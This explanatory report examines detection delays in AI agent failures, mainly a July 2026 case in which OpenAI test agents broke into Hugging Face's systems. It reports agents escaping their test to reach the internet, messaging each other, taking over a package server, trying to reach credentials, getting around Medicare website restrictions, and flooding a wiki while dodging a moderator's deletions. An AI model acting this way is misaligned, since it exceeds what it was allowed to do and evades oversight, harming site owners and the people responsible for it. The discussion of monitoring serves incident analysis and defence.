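When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, each company discovered its side of the breach separately, so the incident has two detection delays.

Hugging Face was the quicker of the two. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* puts the first recovered action at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, on a system outside Hugging Face. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July. The campaign lasted about four and a half days, including two and a half inside Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) counts 17,613 actions, an average of about 160 an hour, although the rate rose sharply on the third day.

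Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system much like the layered monitors that Google and OpenAI describe. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), language models filter everyday noise out of its security records, and a combination of the remaining signals revealed the break-in. The agents entered on a Saturday and lost access on the Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

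Failed actions were one earlier signal. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the about 17,600 actions achieved nothing. Hugging Face's controls also blocked 84 attempts to reach stored credentials and keys. A refund agent that made 84 forbidden requests in a weekend would stand out if anyone were counting blocked requests. A company under attack has a harder time spotting this signal, because it sees only the actions that touch its own systems, which outsiders probe all the time.

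OpenAI took much longer. Its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, dates the relevant activity from 8 July, when the agents reached the public internet. On 19 July, eleven days later, OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alert that led to the discovery. Hugging Face had cut off access six days earlier. The alert concerned unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems, and staff connected it with Hugging Face on 20 July, after they found stolen credentials and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

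There had been several earlier signals:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or monitors noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | An agent scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | An outage, then evidence that agents had taken over a server that supplied software packages | OpenAI took the server offline and tightened access; tests resumed on 7 July |
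| 19 July | Unusual requests involving the same kind of server | OpenAI stopped the test and began containment |

The detection delay depends on which action counts as the first error. If it was the takeover of the package server on 26 June, a monitor raised an alert within about a day. The response was weaker than the detection, because agents kept working in the test environment until 19 or 20 July, apart from a short pause. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

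The engineers who handled the June alert correctly traced it to the test. But cybersecurity tests normally produce odd network activity, so they could easily mistake an escape attempt for the assigned work. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know about the agents' message board in early July, although another team had observed it in May. With a shared record of suspicious behaviour, staff might have connected the two observations.

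The response was faster in a different test, run by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI reports that the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and that staff stopped the related tests and contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI's own test continued for 23 days after its June alert. The one-hour figure does not include any time the activity ran before it was detected.

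The Hugging Face case is little help in estimating how soon a monitor would notice the refund fault, because the agents tried thousands of different actions to reach one goal. OpenAI had also turned off some safeguards for the test, so the case doesn't reliably show how its products behave.

### Searching old records for more cases

After the intrusion, OpenAI began looking for other unauthorized activity by its agents. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the search covers about 50 petabytes of records, uses roughly 7,000 advanced chips, and costs more than $500,000 a day. AI systems pick out possible cases, and human investigators examine the evidence.

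By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations. OpenAI also sends a notice when it can't tell whether information was meant to be public, so a notice doesn't necessarily mean that an agent broke in. NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* reports that OpenAI expected the review to take months. At $500,000 a day, three months would cost about $45 million.

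The search has already found or clarified long gaps between an agent's action and the warning to those affected. For example, an agent got around restrictions on the Australian Medicare website in June, but the authorities didn't hear about it until September. OpenAI may have known earlier, so this gap can't be treated as a detection delay, though the effect on the website's owner was much the same.

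The refund shop has an exact rule for identifying a misdirected refund, so it could find every one since launch with a single database query. OpenAI has no such rule for deciding whether an agent went beyond its task, so it has to reconstruct what the agent was trying to do, what it had permission to do, and sometimes what a website's owner intended.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes another case, in which OpenAI's agents added roughly 17,000 posts to a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The problem was obvious to anyone who looked at the site. An alert on the number of edits would have gone off almost immediately, but few people set alerts on a wiki that hardly anyone uses. A moderator noticed and began deleting pages, and TechSpot reports that one agent responded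 by making a backup whose name came last alphabetically.

OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the wiki episode. Outside researchers disclosed it in September, after rebuilding the deleted pages from the site's edit history.

### Why these cases give no typical detection time

Companies rarely publish failures they caught early. If the refund shop's invariant blocks the first bad refund, an engineer corrects the prompt and nobody outside the company hears about it. But if the fault runs for six weeks, customers, banks or journalists may force the shop to explain. Published cases therefore overrepresent failures that took a long time to detect.

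Published cases can greatly overstate how long failures usually last. Suppose 1,000 companies each have one agent failure, and 900 of these failures end within a day while the other 100 run for six weeks. If companies publish 1% of the short failures and half of the long ones, the public learns of 9 short failures and 50 long ones. A reader would conclude that agent failures usually run for six weeks, although 90% end within a day.

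Published cases, like New Relic's outage times, also leave out faults that nobody has found, which causes an error in the opposite direction. The 44 days at Instagram may be long for a fault that a company catches, but some faults that are still running may already have lasted longer.

Whether a failure is published also depends on the type of harm. Meta had to report the Instagram breach because it involved personal information, and Maine's form includes the dates of the breach and its discovery. A shop that sends its own money to the wrong cards may have no similar duty to report it. The accounting agent's loop was short, but a $50,000 bill made it worth describing in a report.

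Larger collections of public reports also can't show how many faults companies stopped within minutes. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the security vendor Cyera, examined more than 7,200 public reports and verified 344 cases of damage by agents between September 2023 and May 2026. No outside attacker was involved in 188 of them, which establishes that agents cause real damage without an attack.

The cases also come from such different settings that an average of their detection times would mean very little. The Instagram tool served a company's customers, the accounting agent and Meta's forum agent did internal work, and the Hugging Face intrusion came from a test.

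To estimate detection delay fairly, companies would need to record every fault they find, including those that a check stops at once, and use their logs to date the first wrong action. Planting test faults would help account for the ones nobody finds. If a company plants 20 harmless errors in a year and its monitors detect 15, it can roughly estimate its detection delay and the share of errors it misses, at least for errors of that kind.

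In the table, a dash marks a detail that the accounts cited above do not establish.

| Case and setting | First wrong action | Discovery | Halt | Number of actions | Found by | Signal available earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram recovery tool (customer deployment) | 17 April 2026 | 31 May, after 44 days | Same day | Up to 20,225 accounts taken over | Probably outsiders | Reset links to addresses not on file |
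| Accounting agent (internal business use) | — | — | Apparently within an hour | More than 15,000 calls | — | Calls per minute |
| Meta's forum agent (internal use) | — | — | About two hours after the exposure began | One piece of wrong advice | — | An unapproved post; a sudden widening of access |
| Hugging Face intrusion, from OpenAI's side (internal test) | 8 July 2026 | 19 July, after 11 days | 19–20 July | About 17,600 | Security monitoring | Alerts on 27 June and 5 July |
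| Hugging Face intrusion, from Hugging Face's side | 11 July 2026 | By 13 July | 13 July | Part of the 17,600 | AI-assisted review of security records | Refused requests for credentials |
| UK AI Security Institute test | — | 28 July 2026 | About an hour after detection | — | Security monitoring | — |
| Australian Medicare website (OpenAI agent) | June 2026 | —; authorities told in September | — | — | — | A refusal followed by another way in |
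| Knight Capital (trading software without AI) | 1 August 2012 | Same morning | After about 45 minutes | More than 4 million orders | — | 97 emails before the market opened |
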